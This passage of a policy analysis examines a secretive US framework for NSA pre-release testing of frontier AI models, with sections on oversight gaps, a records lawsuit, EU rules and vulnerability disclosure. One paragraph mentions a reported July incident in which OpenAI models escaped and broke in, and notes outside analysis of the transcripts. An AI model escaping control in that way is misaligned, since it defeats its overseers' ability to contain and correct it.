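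Speed is a good argument for a voluntary scheme. Officials finished the framework about 60 days after the signing, and they can revise it without going through Congress, where Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, judged in September that agreement on federal AI regulation was almost unimaginable this year. The administration also says in the order's opening section that it refuses to stifle innovation with burdensome rules, and such rules would burden small companies most. A start-up with 20 employees might need lawyers just to prove that its model was exempt from a licensing system, but it doesn't have to do anything under the framework.

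Small companies may face other disadvantages. Just Security argues that the largest developers benefit from a scheme they help design, because they gain the government's endorsement and a say in who gets early access, while smaller rivals struggle to catch up. A start-up that ignores the framework saves the legal fees but could lose a federal contract to a competitor that took part.

Jones Walker, another law firm, has nearly the opposite complaint to Tillipman's. It argues that the framework looks like oversight but includes no power to block a release, and that by cutting government access from 90 days to 30 the administration treated review as a burden on competitiveness rather than a safeguard. Both could be right, since the framework may draw in every developer that wants federal business and still be unable to stop any of them from releasing a dangerous model.

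A developer's freedom to refuse therefore depends on its business. One with no federal customers and a model below the threshold risks little by ignoring the framework, and open-weight models are reportedly exempt. A company like OpenAI or Google risks far more. The best evidence of informal pressure may be the NSA's reported request that developers pause cryptography research, since no public order required a pause. It is unclear whether all of them complied, and any that did may have agreed that the research was dangerous. VandeHei's unsourced report that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models would be stronger evidence if confirmed.

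### Binding rules in Europe, and proposals for them in America

Developers that sell in the European Union have less choice. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale or order its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before a release, so it isn't a licensing system either. But a developer that refuses to let the Commission evaluate its model risks a fine under a published law, which it can contest in court.

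Several American developers have asked for binding rules at home. In June an OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems, according to Just Security. That month Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law covering catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). By September the requests had become more urgent, but neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). In October a draft bill from Anthropic leaked, which put the company on the defensive (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*).

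A bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general also wants a federal law. They asked congressional leaders to establish federal oversight of AI development and a system of international cooperation, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *AG Brown and bipartisan coalition call on Congress to protect Americans*. The House bill to put CAISI into law would give one of the government's testers a firmer legal basis, but that would not by itself require developers to submit to its tests.

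VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day at the start of December. Amodei's proposals went well beyond the June order. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) lists mandatory risk assessments, independent audits with evaluators working inside the companies, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to help build the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. Congress would have to grant that power, since section 3(c) disclaims that kind of authority.

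Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. Just Security makes much the same accusation against the voluntary framework. A statute would at least have to pass Congress, where smaller developers could argue against it in public, whereas the framework's drafters consulted a few large companies and have still not published the result.

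## Who checks the NSA's judgments?

The June executive order provides for no appeal against the NSA director's decisions, no review by outside experts and no report to Congress. The official text, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), requires him to consult other officials, all of whom work for the president. If he sets the threshold for a covered frontier model in the wrong place, people outside the government may find out only when something goes wrong.

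### One official with two jobs

Mingyan Liu's main criticism in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an October proposal for the research group Federation of American Scientists, is that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu argues that this leaves no outsider with the right expertise to catch the director's mistakes.

The order only partly supports this reading, because other officials help design the benchmarks and the order names nobody to apply the threshold to a particular model. But the NSA knows far more about attacking networks than the Treasury does, and the other officials may well defer to it.

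Many regulators both write and apply a standard, but outsiders can usually check their work, unlike the NSA's. Tech Policy Press cites drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where the government publishes criteria or invites comments, and courts, journalists and independent experts can eventually review the records.

The best reply to Liu is that the terms for covered models are voluntary, so a mistake does less harm than it would under a licensing system. This holds when the NSA wrongly labels a model as covered, since a developer that takes part loses a month at most. But if the NSA wrongly clears a dangerous model, the public may get it before defenders have had a head start. Developers have good reason to contest a wrong label but not a wrong clearance, so an outside assessor would be most useful for catching dangers that the NSA missed.

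Liu wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Universities and nonprofit organisations run these centres for the government under long-term agreements. Liu suggests four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the approval scheme for cloud services.

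Liu accepts that this would take time and money but thinks the cost is manageable, because the centres already have Pentagon contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. These resources address the setup cost better than the delay. If the government has a model for 30 days and an assessor needs 10, the NSA has 20 left unless the two work at the same time. A centre could instead check the benchmark once, before anyone uses it, and then repeat a sample of the tests on each model. That would be cheaper and might catch a setup error, like the one in Britain's Zero Energy range, before it affected a result.

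The centres' independence is a harder problem. Their agreements restrict outside work, so the centres do not rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. But the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, sponsors all four, and the NSA sponsors one, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. The Software Engineering Institute also helped build the platform for Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws. Liu treats these working relationships as an advantage. They would help an assessor get started, but a centre that embarrassed the NSA might worry about its next contract. The centres would probably be good at finding honest technical mistakes but less dependable in a dispute about the NSA's motives.

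Another proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, would partly avoid this. It calls for a new centre of this kind under the Commerce Department to develop ways to measure and evaluate models. The NSA's parent department would not fund it, although Commerce also answers to the president.

Liu's other recommendation is easier to adopt. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A hypothetical rule might admit any company whose software runs in at least 1,000 hospitals and that can keep a model secure, even if it isn't already the developer's customer. Publishing such a rule would reveal nothing about the hacking tests. It could also help independent and open-source programmers. Protect Democracy complains that they seem to have no way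 to become trusted partners.

### The lawsuit over the framework

On 1 September, Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that wants the voluntary framework published, sued the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the White House science office and the Office of the National Cyber Director (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The NSA is not a defendant, though its director helped design the framework. A 1959 law lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities, so a request to the agency would probably have failed.

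The nonprofit asked for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms they had accepted and the legal basis for the scheme. It also asked for a fast answer, because new models come out every few weeks and information about how officials reviewed the last one is soon out of date. The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources.

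Protect Democracy then asked the court to order the government to hand over, by 30 September, whatever it could not lawfully withhold. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that people would otherwise have to make decisions without seeing the rules. Its examples include investors and California legislators considering their own AI standards.

In mid-September the science office released the first records, 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. They showed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. The nonprofit narrowed its request at about the same time, and on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records that it said matched the narrower version.

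Bot Mutiny sets out the government's reasons for secrecy, some of which look stronger than others. For the framework itself, officials cite national security, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 and the protection for internal government advice. The 2015 law shields certain information that companies share about cyber threats, so it is not obvious why it would cover rules that officials wrote. Courts have generally refused to let agencies use the protection for internal advice to hide policies they have adopted and now apply. The government separately argues that these are presidential communications, which can stay private even after a decision.

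Officials identified only one record as dealing with the scheme's legal basis, a draft of the executive order dated 24 May, three days after Trump called off the first signing. It includes a discussion of the government's legal authority between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, but the public cannot read what they wrote.

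No court appears to have ruled on these grounds yet. If Protect Democracy wins, it will get documents, but the case cannot change the threshold or establish whether the NSA applied it correctly to any model.

### Complaints about an "ad-hoc" strategy

Lawmakers had begun to complain before the lawsuit. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that some were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat in the House, called it "disappointing" that the White House had blocked the framework's release, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

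The charge fits what happened in June, when officials imposed export controls on two Anthropic models and lifted them 18 days later. A settled framework is supposed to prevent such improvisation, but lawmakers who cannot read the framework have no way to tell whether officials are following it.

Some of the pressure to publish the framework came from the president's own side of politics. Semafor reported in September that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had urged the White House to release it. The letter to Trump from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others praised the administration's efforts to advance AI safely before asking for the framework. Smaller and open-source developers also worried that the rules would entrench the largest firms, according to Fortune (2026).

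### What has to stay secret

Defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and noted that the document was still changing, according to the Daily Signal. National security is a good reason to hide the hacking tests. It may also justify hiding the names of trusted partners, because foreign spies could use a list to learn which companies hold an unreleased model.

Neither argument is as strong for the procedure. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Officials could publish a dated draft and revise it later. They also showed the seven pages to a roomful of companies in August, so it is hard to believe that all of them are too sensitive to release.

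Protect Democracy contrasts the government's silence with the response to July's escape and break-in by OpenAI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page report, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. Protect Democracy argues that outside researchers like these cannot know whether the framework tests for this kind of escape. The comparison has limits, because a report on a past break-in helps attackers less than a description of what an unreleased model can still do. But officials could disclose whether they test for escapes without describing the tests.

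The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers, which partly answers the charge that nobody can examine the NSA's conclusions. A developer that received a detailed assessment could compare it with its own results and point out mistakes, and a researcher with a security clearance could look for flaws in the method. However, officials choose who sees an assessment and when, and no researcher seems to have publicly confirmed receiving one.

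Tech Policy Press suggests a compromise modeled on export controls for computer hardware, which use public measures such as processor speed. Officials would keep the hacking tests classified but publish a rough screen, based on computing power or ability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The screen would need regular updates, and one based on computing power would miss a small model that hacks unusually well. Still, a start-up could use it to decide whether to call the government.

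### Flaws the NSA might want to keep

A model that finds unknown flaws in software is valuable to a spy agency, but each flaw is useful only until someone fixes it. The government decides what to do with such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the interests that different agencies have in a flaw.

The White House published the rules in 2017. An agency that discovers a flaw not publicly known submits it to a board of officials from the intelligence agencies and from civilian departments such as the Treasury and Commerce. The board considers how widely people use the software, how likely a foreign hacker is to find the same flaw, and how much intelligence the flaw could yield. It then decides whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret for a time. The NSA has a seat on the board and provides its secretariat.

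The NSA does not always argue for keeping flaws secret. Daniel (2026) recalls in *After the Flood*, an article written with Jason Healey, that the agency's own hackers thought some flaws were so dangerous that they wanted to tell the software's makers.

The 2017 rules apply to new flaws that agencies discover, whatever tool they use, so they seem to cover flaws that NSA staff find with a developer's model. But under the same rules, an agreement with a private company can limit what the government may disclose. The nondisclosure terms in the June order are meant to protect the developer, which would normally want the flaws fixed, but a badly drafted term could give officials a reason not to disclose a flaw. No official appears to have explained publicly how the process works for models on loan.

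The number of flaws is also a problem. Daniel and Healey argue that the process has to change because AI will find so many. If the board spent half an hour on each of 10,000 flaws, roughly the number that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found, it would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time meetings. In practice officials would have to decide in bulk, so the default rule would determine what happened to most flaws.

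There is no public evidence that the NSA has kept to itself a flaw it found while testing a developer's model, or that it has skewed a judgment about a model so that it could use the model. So far, critics can point only to a conflict of interest. That conflict could also affect the choice of trusted partners. Some of the flaws that partners fix would otherwise give the NSA a way into foreign networks, so an agency that thought only about spying would want few partners and want them to start late. The emails in the Protect Democracy case suggest that the White House cyber office handles clearances for partners, which offers some protection against this.

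The NSA also has strong reasons to get flaws fixed, because American officials use much of the same software as the agency's targets. Its public warning in December about encryption suggests that these reasons can prevail.

An older case shows how keeping a flaw secret can do harm even when the agency has no bad intent. The NSA had kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for its own hacking. After the NSA lost control of its hacking tools, Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, but many computers still lacked it in April, when hackers published the tool that exploited the flaw. A month later, the WannaCry attack used that tool to disrupt British hospitals and many other victims.

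One remedy would be to make disclosure the default by sending every flaw that officials find during a model's test to Gold Eagle, unless the board votes to keep it secret. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts consider the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown but think it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

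### What overseers can see and compel

Several bodies have some power to check the NSA, but the June order gives none of them a specific duty to review its judgments about AI models.

| Who | What they can see | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional intelligence committees | Classified briefings, documents and budgets | Testimony and documents, by subpoena |
| The NSA's inspector general | The agency's internal records, including classified ones | Documents, but not a change in policy |
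| Federal courts | The evidence in a case that someone brings | The release of records or an end to unlawful conduct |
| Developers | Their own models and tests, and whatever officials share | Nothing, though they can decline to take part |

The intelligence committees are formally the strongest of these. By law, the president must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and they help decide how much money the NSA gets. They learn things the public does not, as Senator Mark Warner's account of Gen. Rudd's remark about Mythos showed. But members usually cannot repeat what they hear, and the minority party cannot issue a subpoena by itself. The NSA might also treat model testing as cybersecurity work rather than an intelligence activity, which could leave the committees with less information than they expect.

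Other members of Congress have to rely mainly on public texts. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide to the order for lawmakers, came out on 9 July, before officials had finished the framework. Even a committee with full access would have to work out whom to question, because VandeHei's report of rejected models does not make clear which office rejected them.

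Bills before Congress would fill some of the gaps. According to Tech Policy Press, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security tests of frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident, but not when the NSA has wrongly cleared a model.

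The NSA's inspector general is better placed to examine a particular decision, because its investigators can read the classified test results and interview the people who ran the tests. They could check whether the agency followed its own procedure and whether its hacking units influenced the outcome. They can recommend changes but cannot order them. The Pentagon's inspector general can also investigate the NSA, but the secretary of war may halt some inquiries on national security grounds if he tells Congress. The president can remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed the Pentagon's in January 2025. Neither office has announced a review of the model tests.

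Judges can demand evidence that neither the public nor a developer could get. When a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in August, she relied on officials' words and actions to conclude that they had wanted to make a public example of the company. In a records case, a judge can read the disputed documents in private. But somebody first has to bring a case, and the June order doesn't give anyone a right to sue over a determination. A developer whose model the NSA labels as covered might struggle to show legal injury, since the label alone doesn't prohibit anything. Courts also tend to defer to the government on national security, as the appeals court in Washington did when it upheld the Pentagon's other designation of Anthropic.

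Developers know their models better than any of these bodies. They can run their own hacking tests, hire outside testers and publish the results, and they would probably notice if the NSA greatly overrated a model's abilities. But they may not know which tests the agency used, and confidentiality terms could stop them from discussing what they learned. They also want government contracts, which could make them reluctant to criticize the agency. If the NSA underrated a model, its developer might be the only outsider able to tell, but its interest in selling the model could discourage it from saying so.
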